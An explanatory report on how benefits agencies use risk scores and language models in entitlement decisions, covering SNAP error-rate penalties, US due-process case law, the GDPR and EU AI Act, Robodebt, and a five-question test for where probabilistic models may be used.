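# Using stochastic AI systems in public benefits and entitlement administration

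## How benefit decisions are made and where an uncertain model can enter

Public benefits are payments and services that a government provides to people in circumstances the law describes, such as losing a job, earning too little to buy food, becoming disabled or growing old. Many are entitlements, which the law obliges the agency to pay, in a set amount, to anyone who meets the conditions. Agencies have used computers to run these programmes for decades, and many now also use artificial intelligence to read documents, answer claimants' questions or pick out cases that look wrong. Much of what these newer tools produce is an estimate, but the agency must pay an entitlement in the exact amount the law sets.

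A benefits officer must award a household the amount the rules set. If that is $302 a month, then $290 and $314 are both errors, and the household can demand a correction. By contrast, an arts council awarding discretionary grants from a fixed fund can prefer one good application to another and stop when the money runs out. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025), a study of how US states decide claims, starts by quoting Justice Brennan's statement in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, a 1970 US Supreme Court case, that public assistance is "not mere charity".

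A grant-maker's job is to rank applicants, though it may do this badly if it relies on a model's estimates of their merit. An agency administering entitlements must instead pay everyone who meets the legal conditions. If it paid by probable eligibility, it would pay some people who do not qualify and refuse others who do. Some conditions require judgement, such as whether a worker quit for a reason the law accepts, and two careful officers may disagree. The law still treats the question as having an answer, and whoever hears an appeal must decide it.

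### One claim from start to finish

A cook with two children whose restaurant cuts her shifts might apply to the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the US food assistance programme that most Americans call food stamps. She fills in a form online or at a local office. Federal rules require an interview, in which an eligibility worker goes through her answers and checks papers that prove her address and income. Offices often hold interviews only during working hours, when she may be on shift, and Ho and colleagues note that people commonly name the interview as the largest barrier to getting SNAP.

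The worker also searches state and federal databases and may contact an employer or a doctor, according to the anti-hunger campaign No Kid Hungry's *SNAP Payment Error Rate* (2026). In unemployment insurance, the agency asks the former employer why the job ended. If the employer's account differs from the claimant's, an adjudicator has to go back to one or both of them, which can take weeks.

After fact-finding, the agency has a list of facts about the household, such as its size, wages and rent. It applies the rules to these facts to reach a decision and calculate an amount. There are many rules (Ho and colleagues give a figure of 3,600 distinct requirements for unemployment insurance), but the same facts should lead to the same result. The agency then pays. SNAP offices have 30 days from the application to do so, a deadline that twenty states met less than 80% of the time in 2023.

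After benefits start, the cook has to prove her circumstances again at intervals that the state chooses, from six months to two years or more. In between, the agency may compare her record with another database, which is called data matching, or a reviewer may pull her case. If the check shows that the agency paid too much, it must recover the excess from her. If it paid too little, it must make up the difference. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which oversees SNAP, explains in *SNAP Quality Control* that states must do this for the office's own miscalculations as well as the household's omissions, so she can end up owing money because a clerk mistyped her rent.

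When an agency refuses, cuts or ends a person's benefit, or claims money back, it must send them a notice that gives the decision, the reasons and the way to appeal. An appeal leads to a hearing. In unemployment insurance, either the worker or the employer can appeal, and an administrative law judge hears the case.

A model could be used at nearly any step of a benefit decision, such as reading a payslip, choosing which files a reviewer pulls, or drafting the notice. An interviewer who catches a misread payslip can correct it in a few minutes, but an error that nobody catches carries through to the calculation, the payment, the later review and perhaps a debt the recipient is told to repay.

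### Rule engines, risk scores and language models

Officials, vendors and journalists use "the algorithm" for at least three different things.

A rule engine is software that applies written rules to given facts, without estimating anything, and always returns the same result for the same facts. It can still be wrong. If the programmer misread the regulation, the engine will underpay every household the misread rule applies to, every month. But an auditor can reproduce the mistake, trace it to a line of code and list the people it affected.

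A risk score is a statistical model's estimate of how likely a case is to contain an error or fraud. The developer fits the model to past cases, each labeled by whether reviewers found something wrong. The score is uncertain even though the model returns the same number, say 0.72, every time it runs on the cook's file. If the model is well calibrated, about 72 of every 100 files with that score contain an error or fraud, but reviewers cannot tell from the score which ones.

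A language model is an AI model that reads and produces text. It calculates a probability for each possible next fragment of text and usually draws one at random, so when asked the same question about the same smudged payslip, it can answer $1,280 on one run and $1,820 on the next. The operator can switch off the random draw, which removes most of the variation, but the model can still misread $1,280 as $1,820 every time.

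A stochastic system produces estimates that will be wrong in some share of cases, or outputs that can vary between runs on the same input. Risk scores fit the first part of this definition, language models fit both, and rule engines fit neither. Product labels don't reliably show whether a system is stochastic. Ho and colleagues report that one state agency claimed its system had "taught itself" all of the state's eligibility rules. Software that infers rules from examples is estimating them, no matter how often it is right.

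Agencies often run these systems in sequence, and the result is then only as reliable as the least reliable system. Suppose a programme reduces the benefit by 30 cents for each extra dollar of income. A language model reads a cook's monthly pay as $1,820 when it was $1,280, the rule engine calculates correctly from that figure, and she loses $162 a month. An audit of the rule engine would find no error. If an input is a guess, the result is also a guess, however exact the arithmetic. Australia's Robodebt scheme calculated debts from averaged incomes in this way and demanded precise sums that people did not owe.

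Small error rates also add up across the facts in a case. If a model reads each of five facts correctly 98% of the time, and the mistakes are independent, it will get at least one fact wrong in about 10% of cases (1 − 0.98⁵). Some of these mistakes won't change the amount, but others will wrongly put a household over an income limit and end its benefit entirely.

Human caseworkers also make errors. The US Department of Labor audits a sample of each state's unemployment decisions and expects 75% to pass. Ho and colleagues found that between 2010 and 2019 states met that standard only 52% of the time. A fair test of a model therefore compares it with the office's actual performance.

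### The kinds of error

An overpayment is money paid beyond what a claimant is entitled to. An underpayment gives a household on the programme less than it is legally due. A wrongful denial happens when the agency refuses, cuts or ends a benefit it owes. A false accusation happens when the agency accuses an honest claimant of fraud, as Michigan's unemployment agency did to tens of thousands of people through an automated system.

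Fraud requires intent, so falsely accusing someone of it is a different kind of mistake from calculating the wrong benefit amount. The American Public Human Services Association, which represents state agencies, states in *Fraud Prevention & Response Efforts in the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program* (2026) that office mistakes and honest misunderstandings are not fraud unless someone formally establishes intent. A computer comparison can show that two income figures differ, but not why.

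Auditors look for overpayments because they cost the treasury money. A wrongful denial saves the treasury money, and it may go unnoticed if the person denied gives up.

### SNAP's payment error rate

More than 37 million people received SNAP in March 2026, nearly 5 million fewer than a year earlier (ABC News, *Dozens of states could face new costs because of high error rates*, 2026). The program's payment error rate, the most closely watched accuracy figure in US welfare, is the sum of overpayments and underpayments divided by the benefits issued. For the fiscal year ending September 2025, USDA (2026) put the national rate at 10.62%, or $10.1 billion.

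Together, states re-examine about 50,000 cases a year. USDA reviews roughly half of those again and uses a regression on the two sets of findings to estimate each state's rate. The national rate is an average of the state rates, with more weight for states that issue more benefits.

The SNAP payment error rate adds overpayments and underpayments together. The 2024 rate of 10.93% consisted of 9.26% overpaid and 1.67% underpaid, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *SNAP*. The rate measures dollars, not households, so 10.62% does not mean that one family in ten got the wrong amount. It also excludes small errors, with a tolerance of $57 in 2025, according to a statistical explainer by leppekja, *Do states accurately determine eligibility and benefits?* The rate does not measure fraud. USDA describes the errors as largely unintentional, although the Trump administration has characterised them as fraud,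 waste and abuse, as CBS News reported in *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud* (2026).

The largest gap in the payment error rate is that it leaves out households that wrongly get nothing. Federal rules split the reviews into two samples, one of current recipients and one of households that the state refused, suspended or cut off, and only the first is used to calculate the rate. If a state owes a family $300 and pays $200, the missing $100 counts, but if it wrongly turns the family away, the missing $300 does not. The Food Research & Action Center, an anti-hunger group, points out that a state that denied every application would have a payment error rate of zero (FRAC, 2026).

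USDA tracks refusals through a separate figure, the case and procedural error rate, or CAPER. In fiscal year 2024 the overall rate was 43.81%, with South Dakota at 7.07% and Georgia at 82.30% (USDA, *Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program*, 2025). A correct refusal with a late or unclear letter also counts as an error, so a rate above 50% doesn't mean, as FRAC claims, that a state wrongfully denied or cut off more than half of its eligible applicants and participants. USDA's *SNAP Case and Procedural Error Rates* shows that in 2023, when the overall rate was 44.5%, the decision itself was wrong in 17% of cases. FRAC has a stronger complaint about errors the CAPER misses. When an applicant is denied because they couldn't get through to a caseworker for the interview, the state records the denial as proper.

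### The law that puts a price on errors

The federal government has always paid the full cost of SNAP benefits. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act, the tax and spending law that President Trump signed in July 2025, ends that for states with a payment error rate of 6% or more.

| State's payment error rate | Share of benefits the state pays | Where states stood on 2025 rates |
|---|---|---|
| Under 6% | 0% | Nebraska (5.9%) and eight others |
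| 6% to under 8% | 5% | New Jersey |
| 8% to under 10% | 10% | Missouri (8.7%), about $150 million a year |
| 10% or more | 15% | Florida, New York |

For the first year, which begins on 1 October 2027, a state may use its 2025 or 2026 SNAP error rate. After that, the rate from three years earlier applies. States at 13.34% or above get extra time, which they could lose by lowering their rates too soon. Ballotpedia's *USDA releases SNAP error rate data* describes New Mexico's benefits director taking a "strategic approach" to the timing of fixes for this reason.

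Congress has attached exact financial consequences to each state's SNAP payment error rate, which is an estimate. Bauer and Schanzenbach (2026) point out in *The SNAP state cost-shift policy leaves the program's existence to chance* that the rate comes from a sample, on average fewer than a thousand cases per state, so chance alone moves the rate and the state's bill from year to year. Nebraska's 5.9% might have come out above 6% with a slightly different sample of files.

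States pay no penalty for a high CAPER, so a state can lower its bill either by getting benefit amounts right or by asking for so much paperwork that families with complicated incomes drop out. FRAC reports that many states have shortened certification periods and increased verification, and that Arizona's caseload fell 50% between January 2025 and February 2026. Stricter work requirements took effect in the same period, so the caseload figures alone can't show how much of the fall comes from the pressure on error rates.

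As of 8 December 2026, Congress had not delayed the October 2027 start. On 6 December, the agriculture committees' leaders from both parties released a farm bill that would move it to fiscal year 2030 (Times Republican, *Farm bill deal would delay increased state cost-share for nutrition assistance*, 2026). The House Freedom Caucus, a group of conservative Republicans, objected at once. Cameron (2026), in *Farm bill complicates efforts to avert government shutdown*, quotes a policy analyst who rates the bill's chances of passage "a toss-up at best".

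A checking tool that a state installs now can lower the state's share no earlier than fiscal year 2030. Under the present law, the 2025 and 2026 rates determine the bills for 2028 and 2029, and fiscal year 2026 ended on 30 September.

### Where benefits offices use AI at the end of 2026

Ho and colleagues sort the states' experiments into three waves: fraud detection, then chatbots, then help with deciding claims. All three are now in use. *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* (Blake, 2026) reports that Michigan and Nevada run software that flags likely SNAP errors for caseworkers, that West Virginia expects its version to be fully working by early 2027, and that Florida has set aside $4 million for one. Officials in Michigan, Nevada and West Virginia say that caseworkers still make the decisions.

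Some AI tools deal with claimants directly. Axios reported in *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* that some states have chatbots to answer questions about eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. It also reported that New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini model to simplify how people submit information for unemployment claims. Advocates told Axios that they saw little evidence of safeguards.

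States are now making significant changes to their policies and operations, but lasting cuts in error rates take time, according to APHSA (2026). Many state systems are decades old, and new software needs federal permission, Elaine Waxman of the Urban Institute told Marketplace in *New farm bill would give states more time to fix SNAP errors* (2026). Staff then have to learn to use the software.

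## What the law requires of an automated benefit decision

A benefits agency has only the powers its statute gives it. It may cut a payment only for reasons the law lists, on the kind of evidence the law accepts, and through people or machines the law allows to decide. If the agency uses a model in a way that breaks one of these limits, the resulting decisions are unlawful even if the model's estimates are accurate.

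Some legislatures have specified whether a computer may make benefit decisions. In Britain, section 2 of the Social Security Act 1998 allows it if an officer is responsible for the computer's operation, and Australia's social security law contains a similar power. German social law permits a fully automated decision only if nothing in the case calls for an official's review. For SNAP, US law requires states to use staff hired under merit-system rules to certify households, which makes it hard for a state to let a vendor's model award the benefit alone.

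Statutes also limit what counts as proof. Under the US Computer Matching and Privacy Protection Act of 1988, an agency that finds a discrepancy by matching federal records must generally verify it independently, notify the person and give them time to contest it before cutting a benefit. Australia's Robodebt scheme broke a limit of this kind when officials used a yearly average of people's earnings, although the law required them to assess what people earned each fortnight.

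A designer can test for legality by listing, for each output, the section of the statute that lets the agency act on it. A fraud score of 0.72 fails this test as a ground for cutting SNAP benefits, because the law does not make resembling past offenders a reason to lose them. The agency may be able to use the score to choose which cases to review, but the case file must contain the reason for any cut.

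### Due process in the United States

The Fourteenth Amendment forbids US states to take a person's property without due process of law, and since *Goldberg v. Kelly* the courts have treated a welfare benefit that someone already receives as property. Before the ruling, New York City ended people's payments after a caseworker's review and a letter giving seven days' notice. Recipients could object in writing, but they could not speak to the official who decided or question the people whose information counted against them.

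In Goldberg v. Kelly (1970), the Supreme Court held that New York City had to offer welfare recipients a hearing before ending their benefits. The recipient must get timely notice with detailed reasons, and may bring a lawyer, speak, and question adverse witnesses. An impartial official must then decide based only on the legal rules and the evidence presented at the hearing, and must give reasons. A decision that relies on a risk score not disclosed at the hearing violates the requirement to use only evidence presented there.

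Six years later George Eldridge, whose federal disability benefits the government had ended, argued that he too should have had a hearing first. He lost. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* the Court held that the procedure a person is owed depends on three factors:

- the private interest at stake;
- the risk that the existing procedure will take it away by mistake, and the probable value of additional or different safeguards;
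- the government's interest, including the cost and administrative burden of those safeguards.

The Court reasoned that disability benefits do not depend on financial need and that decisions about them usually rely on standard medical reports, so a full hearing after benefits were cut, with back pay for those who won, was enough. It added that procedures should suit the general run of cases, not the rare exception. A model's error rate therefore matters legally, because courts have to weigh the risk of error in the procedure as a whole. That risk includes how often the software misreads payslips, not just whether it misread one.

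Suppose a state has a language model read payslips when households renew, and cuts the benefit automatically if income seems to have risen. Of 100,000 households, 5,000 earn more than before, and the model reads all of their payslips correctly. Among the other 95,000, it misreads 1% of payslips as showing higher pay. The vendor could truthfully advertise 99% accuracy, but the state would cut benefits for 5,950 households, 950 of them by mistake. That share, about one in six, is the risk of wrongly losing a benefit.

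The cook in the earlier example, who feeds two children on the benefit, loses $162 a month this way. The state could have a caseworker phone each household before cutting anything, which would cost about $40,000 at ten minutes a call and $40 an hour. If the other wrong cuts were the same size as hers, households would lose about $154,000 in total every month until the errors were corrected. A court would then have good reason to require the calls. If the model misread only one payslip in 10,000, there would be nine or ten wrong cuts worth about $1,500 a month in total, and the case for phoning everyone would be weak. In either case, recipients could ask for a hearing before the cut, since SNAP, like the welfare in *Goldberg*, goes to people in need. The error rate affects what the state must do for recipients who don't ask.

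A state defending its model could reply that the *Mathews* Court distrusted "bare statistics". The two sides had offered reversal rates from 3.3% to 58.6% for the same programme, depending on which decisions they counted. The same dispute would arise over a model, because the vendor's 1% and the claimant's one in six are both figures for the same software.

The Supreme Court has never said what error rate is too high. It has left open whether first-time applicants have the same protection as people already receiving a benefit. A claimant needs to know the error rate to base an argument on it, but *Mathews* does not require the agency to measure it.

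### Article 22 of the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data. Under Article 22, a person has the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects or similarly significant ones, and refusing a benefit has legal effects. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) treats this as a prohibition in principle, which applies whether or not anyone invokes it, as the law firm Bristows explains in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*

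The prohibition has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that EU or national law authorises with "suitable measures" to protect the person. A benefits agency will normally need the last exception, because claimants have no contract with it and consent means little from someone who needs the money. This is also the exception under which Article 22 gives claimants the least protection. Article 22 guarantees human intervention, a chance to state one's view and a right to contest the result for decisions based on contract or consent, but it leaves the safeguards for legally authorised decisions to the law that authorises them. The regulation's preamble lists human review and an explanation among those safeguards, but it is not binding. In 2020, a Dutch court struck down the law behind SyRI, a system for finding welfare fraud, for violating the European Convention on Human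 Rights.

The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, closed much of the loophole that the word "solely" seemed to give agencies, which was to have a caseworker give the final approval. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had supplied negative information about a woman to a lender, which refused her a loan. When she asked how SCHUFA had scored her, it told her the score and described its methods in broad terms. It refused to disclose the factors and their weights, citing trade secrecy, and said that its clients made the actual decisions.

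The German court that referred the case saw that if SCHUFA's score did not count as a decision, the loan applicant could not get an explanation from anyone. SCHUFA would not owe her one, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how the score worked. The CJEU held that producing a score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to decide whether to contract with someone.

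Benefits agencies also buy scores from vendors and receive them from other departments, so the CJEU's reasoning probably applies to those agencies. The court did not define "strongly". An agency can count how often its caseworkers depart from the system's suggestions, and if they almost never do, it will struggle to argue that a person made the decision. The law is less clear when a score is used only to refer a file to an investigator, who then gathers evidence and may clear the claimant.

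A second ruling, Case C-203/22, concerns how an automated decision must be explained. An Austrian mobile phone operator turned a customer away because an automated check by the credit firm Dun & Bradstreet had rated her unable to pay €10 a month. The information the firm then gave her showed very good credit standing. The CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release on the judgment, states that the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. Under the judgment, the person is entitled to all relevant information about the procedure and principles used to reach the result, in plain and concise language. A company need not hand over its algorithm. A formula alone would not be enough, but showing how far different data would have changed the outcome may be. If the company claims trade secrecy, it must give the disputed information to the regulator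 or court, which decides what the person may see.

The agency could give such an explanation for a benefit cut in one sentence, telling the cook that it used a monthly income of $1,820 and that the payment would have been $162 higher with $1,280. The cook would spot the mistake at once. To write that sentence, the agency has to store the document, the figure the model took from it, and the rule used to calculate the payment from that figure. Asking a language model afterwards why it read $1,820 isn't enough, because it would generate a new answer that may not match how it reached the figure.

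### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, regulates the systems themselves and sets its strictest requirements for those it classes as high-risk. The high-risk list in *Annex III* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits, or to "grant, reduce, revoke, or reclaim" them. The European Commission's *Essential Services* page classifies typical systems.

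| What the system does | Commission's classification |
|---|---|
| Recommends to a case handler whether to grant unemployment benefit, and how much | High-risk |
| Flags sickness-benefit claims for possible fraud, which an official then investigates | High-risk |
| Answers a case handler's legal questions about one applicant | High-risk |
| Sorts income-support applications by priority | High-risk |
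| Gives a case handler recorded facts, such as the applicant's age | Exempt if the handler reviews them |
| Summarises medical reports for a case handler | Exempt if the handler reviews the reports |
| Translates applications | Exempt |
| Works out which office should handle a claim | Outside the category |

Having an official at the end of the process therefore does not take a system out of the high-risk class. Wilson Sonsini's *Draft Guidelines Clarify Which AI Systems Are High-Risk Under EU AI Act* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from the Commission's draft guidelines, which will not bind courts even when final. The exemptions are for narrow or preparatory tasks, and a system that profiles people cannot qualify for one. They also rest on the assumption that officials check the system's output. A case handler with forty files may read only the model's summary, and something the model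 left out can then determine the outcome of the claim.

The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the agency's duties under the EU AI Act. The agency must follow the supplier's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It must ensure that the input data it controls are relevant and representative, monitor the system, and suspend the system if it presents a risk. It must tell people that it is using the system on them, and it may use only systems listed in the EU's public database. Public bodies must also assess the effect on fundamental rights, as the consultancy INNOQ notes in *Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. The Act requires suppliers to state how accurate the system is but sets no minimum accuracy.

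Agencies must keep the system's logs for at least six months, but they can demand repayment of a benefit years after paying it. An agency that keeps logs only for the minimum period may be unable to show how it calculated the amount it is claiming.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the systems in Annex III. Systems already in use by then need to comply only if their design changes significantly, except that those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agency that launches a tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design therefore has nearly three years before the duties apply.

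The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements, even when an official made the decision with the system's help. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, this right applies from 2 August 2026, and the July amendments did not change the article. But the right covers only decisions that rely on high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not start until December 2027, so a claimant who invokes it before then may not get an explanation. Enforcement is also uneven. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reports that several member states had yet to appoint the authorities that will supervise some systems.

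The Act's definition of AI leaves a larger gap. It generally excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so it probably would not have covered Robodebt's averaging formula. Article 22 of the GDPR, by contrast, applies to automated processing of any kind.

### Britain and Canada

Britain kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but rewrote Article 22 in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, organisations may make significant decisions by automated means alone using most kinds of personal data. They must tell the person about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records, so a department can automate a decision about earnings much more easily than one about a disability. The safeguards mostly help people who act after the decision, and they apply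 only to decisions made without "meaningful human involvement", which ministers can define by regulation.

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making has bound federal departments since 2019. A department must complete the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system on one of four levels according to its effect on people, and publish the result. At the top two levels, a person must make the final decision. The department must also provide notice, an explanation and ways to challenge the decision. The directive covers rule-based software as well as statistical models, so it would apply to a scheme like Robodebt. Because it is government policy rather than a statute, ministers can change it without Parliament. It also does not bind the provinces, which run most social assistance.

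### Australia's missing statute

The royal commission on Robodebt recommended in July 2023 that Australia legislate a framework for automated government decisions. The government accepted all 56 of the commission's recommendations, some only in principle, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. It consulted in 2024 and early 2025 but had not passed such a law by September 2026, when the independent MP Kate Chaney introduced a bill. The bill would require agencies to disclose where they automate, let humans override high-risk decisions, and create a fast right of review. The government is unlikely to support it and says it is still developing its own safeguards, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026).

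Meanwhile, agencies have kept automating. Chaney writes in *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026) that for most of a year an algorithm decided aged-care funding and no official could overrule it. After pressure from the Senate, the government allowed corrections, but only where the result is "clearly incorrect". A commentary from the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2026) argues that a bill on the national disability insurance scheme would remove many of the protections that apply when a person decides.

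A person who wants a court to review an automated letter may first have to show that there is a decision to review. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer relied on a computer-generated letter that seemed to settle his debt. The Federal Court held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding. From 10 December 2026 the Privacy Act will require agencies to disclose in their privacy policies that they use personal information in automated decisions, but this will not entitle anyone to an explanation of their own case.

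### American guidance and state laws

In April 2024 two US departments told states how to use AI in the benefit programmes they fund. The USDA (2024) framework for SNAP classes a tool as "rights-impacting" whether it decides eligibility or only recommends a decision to a caseworker. It classes machine translation the same way when it is used at an eligibility interview without a competent interpreter, which is stricter than the European Commission's view of translation. The Department of Health and Human Services plan (HHS, 2024) lists software that transcribes uploaded documents among the uses unlikely to affect rights. That seems too lenient for payslips, where one wrong digit can change the benefit.

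Both documents carried out President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and took their risk categories from a White House budget office memorandum, M-24-10. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, and the budget office replaced the memorandum that April with M-25-21. It is unclear whether either department still treats its document as current. Claimants lose less from these changes than it seems, because HHS had described its recommendations as "not mandatory" and USDA's framework did not change existing law on staffing, appeals and system approvals, which still applies.

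M-25-21 requires federal agencies to test and monitor "high-impact" AI, which includes systems that affect access to benefits, and to provide human oversight and a way to appeal. It binds the Social Security Administration, which pays federal pensions and disability benefits, but not the states, which run SNAP, Medicaid and unemployment insurance.

State laws fill little of that gap. Since 2024, Connecticut has required its agencies to assess their AI systems for unlawful discrimination. A Texas act in force since January 2026 bars government social scoring and makes agencies tell people when they are dealing with an AI system. Neither law gives people whose benefits have been cut a right to know what the software got wrong, so in most states they still depend on the notice and hearing that *Goldberg* required in 1970.

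## Deciding which steps may rely on a probabilistic model

Most of the laws in the previous section govern how an agency uses a model, and few forbid using one. An official who has to approve a particular tool therefore needs her own test, and five questions address most of what she needs to consider.

1. Does the law fix one right answer? If it does, and ordinary software can work that answer out exactly, the agency has no reason to estimate it.
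2. Does someone check the output before it takes effect? The check counts only if the checker has the evidence, the time and the authority to disagree, since people often accept a computer's suggestion without looking hard at it.
3. Can the output harm the claimant, or only help?
4. Can the agency undo the harm in time? Back pay that arrives in March does not cancel an eviction in January.
5. Can the agency state the reason in legal terms? "Your monthly income was $1,820" is a reason the cook can dispute. A risk score is not.

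Good answers to some of these questions don't make up for a bad answer to another. If the agency cannot state a legal reason, it may use the output to choose where to look but not to make the decision, however well the tool does on the other four questions. If the agency cannot undo a harm in time, a person has to check the output before the agency acts on it.

| Proposed use | One right answer? | Checked first? | Can it harm? | Undone in time? | Legal reason? | Result |
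|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a payslip | Yes, the printed figure | Only if someone compares it with the paper | Yes | Yes, if caught before payment | Yes, the income figure | Acceptable if a person confirms any figure that lowers the benefit |
| Drafting follow-up questions | No | Yes, the adjudicator edits them | Slightly, if a key question is missing | Yes, by asking again | None needed | Acceptable |
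| Fast-tracking likely approvals | No, it sets the order of work | An adjudicator decides the claim | Only by delaying others | Partly | None needed | Acceptable if the agency studies whom it misses |
| Flagging errors in a draft decision | Usually | Yes, by the deciding officer | Yes, if the officer follows a wrong flag | Yes, before the decision goes out | Only what the officer finds | Acceptable if it also looks for underpayments |
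| Ranking cases for review | No | A reviewer examines the file | Yes, through repeated demands for papers | Partly | No | Acceptable only for choosing files |
| Suspending payment | Yes | Not if automatic | Severely | Often not | No | Unacceptable |
| Finding fraud | Yes | Depends on the office | Severely | Rarely | No, a score does not show intent | Unacceptable as a finding |
| Computing the amount | Yes, exactly | Seldom | Yes | Often late | Only with the calculation shown | Rule engine only |

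The answers depend on how an office sets up the tool. A payslip reader fails the second question if its figure goes straight into the calculation without anyone checking it against the payslip. The same product passes in an office where someone checks the figure first.

Officials are most likely to dispute the suspension row, because a suspension sounds temporary and the agency can repay the money later. But a household on food assistance needs the money this month, so US courts require a hearing before an agency cuts benefits. An agency that suspects a problem can keep paying while someone checks.

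Ranking cases for review and fast-tracking approvals both involve sorting a queue, and the software may be nearly identical. But a person at the front of the queue gets an early decision in fast-tracking and a letter demanding bank statements in review.

### A model that can speed a claim but not refuse one

A clear example of a one-sided model is Quick Disability Determinations (QDD), which the US Social Security Administration (SSA) has used nationally since February 2008. SSA pays two disability benefits to people who cannot do substantial work because of a condition that is expected to last at least a year or end in death. State offices make the medical decision.

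A claims representative in a local SSA office records the claimant's conditions, doctors, tests and medicines, then sends the electronic file to the state. The software scores the file when it is sent, to identify claims that are very likely to succeed and whose medical evidence should be easy to get. The scores are based on past application forms from millions of people, according to the Social Security Administration's (2024) inventory of its AI systems.

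The state office has one working day to give a flagged case to an adjudicator experienced in priority claims. *Quick Disability Determination Cases* (Koudou and Dely, 2022) explains that the adjudicator applies the same medical standard as in any other case and that a flag does not guarantee approval. An office can also take a case off the fast track. A wrong flag can therefore at most send a weak claim to an adjudicator early.

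In fiscal year 2020 the model flagged 148,102 of 2.1 million cases, or 7.1%. State offices decided the flagged cases in 27 days on average (median 13), compared with 113 days (median 100) for the rest. SSA's later public figures, which run to 2024, combine QDD with Compassionate Allowances, a fast track for conditions on a predefined list. That list had reached 314 conditions by August 2026, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Social Security adds 14 health conditions to disability fast-track list* (2026).

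Waits for everyone else remain long. Social Security Administration (2025) reported that initial claims took an average of 209 days in November 2025, down from 240 that January. This average covers the whole claim, not just the state's part, so it isn't comparable with the 113 days.

The model does identify very sick people. Koudou and Dely found that among adults who applied in fiscal year 2015 and won their claims, 32.1% of those on the fast track died within a year of applying, compared with 4.5% of the others. People this sick can lose the whole benefit if they have to wait. Martin O'Malley, then SSA commissioner, told Congress that about 30,000 people died in 2023 while their disability claims were pending (*Testimony by Martin O'Malley*).

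Cases the model doesn't flag wait longer because flagged cases go first. In 2020, this added at most about six days to the average wait of the 93% without a flag. That estimate assumes the state offices would otherwise have spread the same total waiting days equally, so that every case waited 107 days. The true delay is probably shorter, since flagged cases have evidence that arrives quickly and would have finished sooner anyway.

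The loss is larger for people the model should have flagged but didn't. The score depends on what is written on the form, and SSA's staff instructions, *Processing Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) Cases* (2024), warn that the software needs complete information and advise caution with abbreviations. The model never scores files that exist only on paper. A man with advanced lung cancer who writes "trouble breathing" may therefore wait three months longer than one whose daughter copies the diagnosis from a hospital letter. Staff can still identify him through a separate procedure for terminal illness, or through the Compassionate Allowances list if they find the diagnosis.

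Under the same instructions, staff are not to tell claimants that they are on the fast track unless asked, so people left off it have little chance to object. Koudou and Dely count the cases the model flagged but not the ones it missed. SSA could estimate the misses by reading the original forms of approved claimants who died within a year without being flagged.

### Three positions on where models belong

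Some legal aid lawyers, campaign groups and legal scholars oppose any use of statistical models in eligibility decisions. Their strongest evidence is the scale of past failures. Kevin De Liban, a former legal aid lawyer in Arkansas, worked with Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy. In 2016 the state cut her home care from eight hours a day to five, and the only explanation she got was that the decision came from a nurse's computer. The Star's *Trump's AI push raises red flags for poorest Americans* reports that some 4,000 others in Arkansas had similar problems, and that 170,000 people in Rhode Island wrongly lost food assistance after the state brought in a new system. Ben Green, a University of Michigan scholar, told the paper that governments often adopt these tools to cut spending, and that this can bias the design towards refusal.

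There is also an argument from principle against letting a model decide entitlement. Entitlement depends on a person's own circumstances, and even a more accurate model would base its output on what is usually true of people with similar records.

The failures are weaker evidence against statistical models than they seem. Rhode Island's general eligibility system applied programme rules, so a ban on statistical models would not have stopped it. A ban on every model used in handling a claim would also end Quick Disability Determinations (QDD) and return dying applicants to the ordinary queue. A narrower rule, that a model's estimate may never be the ground for refusing anyone, withstands both objections and matches the fifth question of the test.

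Others would allow models only where they favour the claimant. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Phase One Report* (2025), from a task force on AI in disability benefits, comes close to this position. Under its principles, SSA should not use AI to limit or impede applicants' rights and should prioritise human decisions. This position is attractive because nobody has to trust the agency's accuracy figures. If a model can only speed up a claim, its mistakes waste some staff time and delay other claims by a few days.

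A model can favour a claimant in a way that hurts her later. States must recover even overpayments caused by their own errors, so a model that settled every smudged payslip in a claimant's favour could leave her with a debt. Favouring the claimant has to mean giving her a quicker decision or another chance to prove her case, not more money than the rules allow. A strict rule that models may only favour claimants would also forbid a tool that catches an overpayment before it goes out, even though that tool would spare her the debt.

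The most permissive view is that agencies should use models wherever they do better than present practice. Ho and colleagues make the best case for it. They argue that due process already depends on the risk of wrongly taking a benefit away, so an agency should measure whether a person or a machine poses the greater risk. Keeping present practice can also harm people. For much of 2020, more than a third of applicants for unemployment insurance waited over a month for benefits. If a tested tool would halve wrongful denials, an agency that rejects it on principle is choosing to allow denials it could have prevented.

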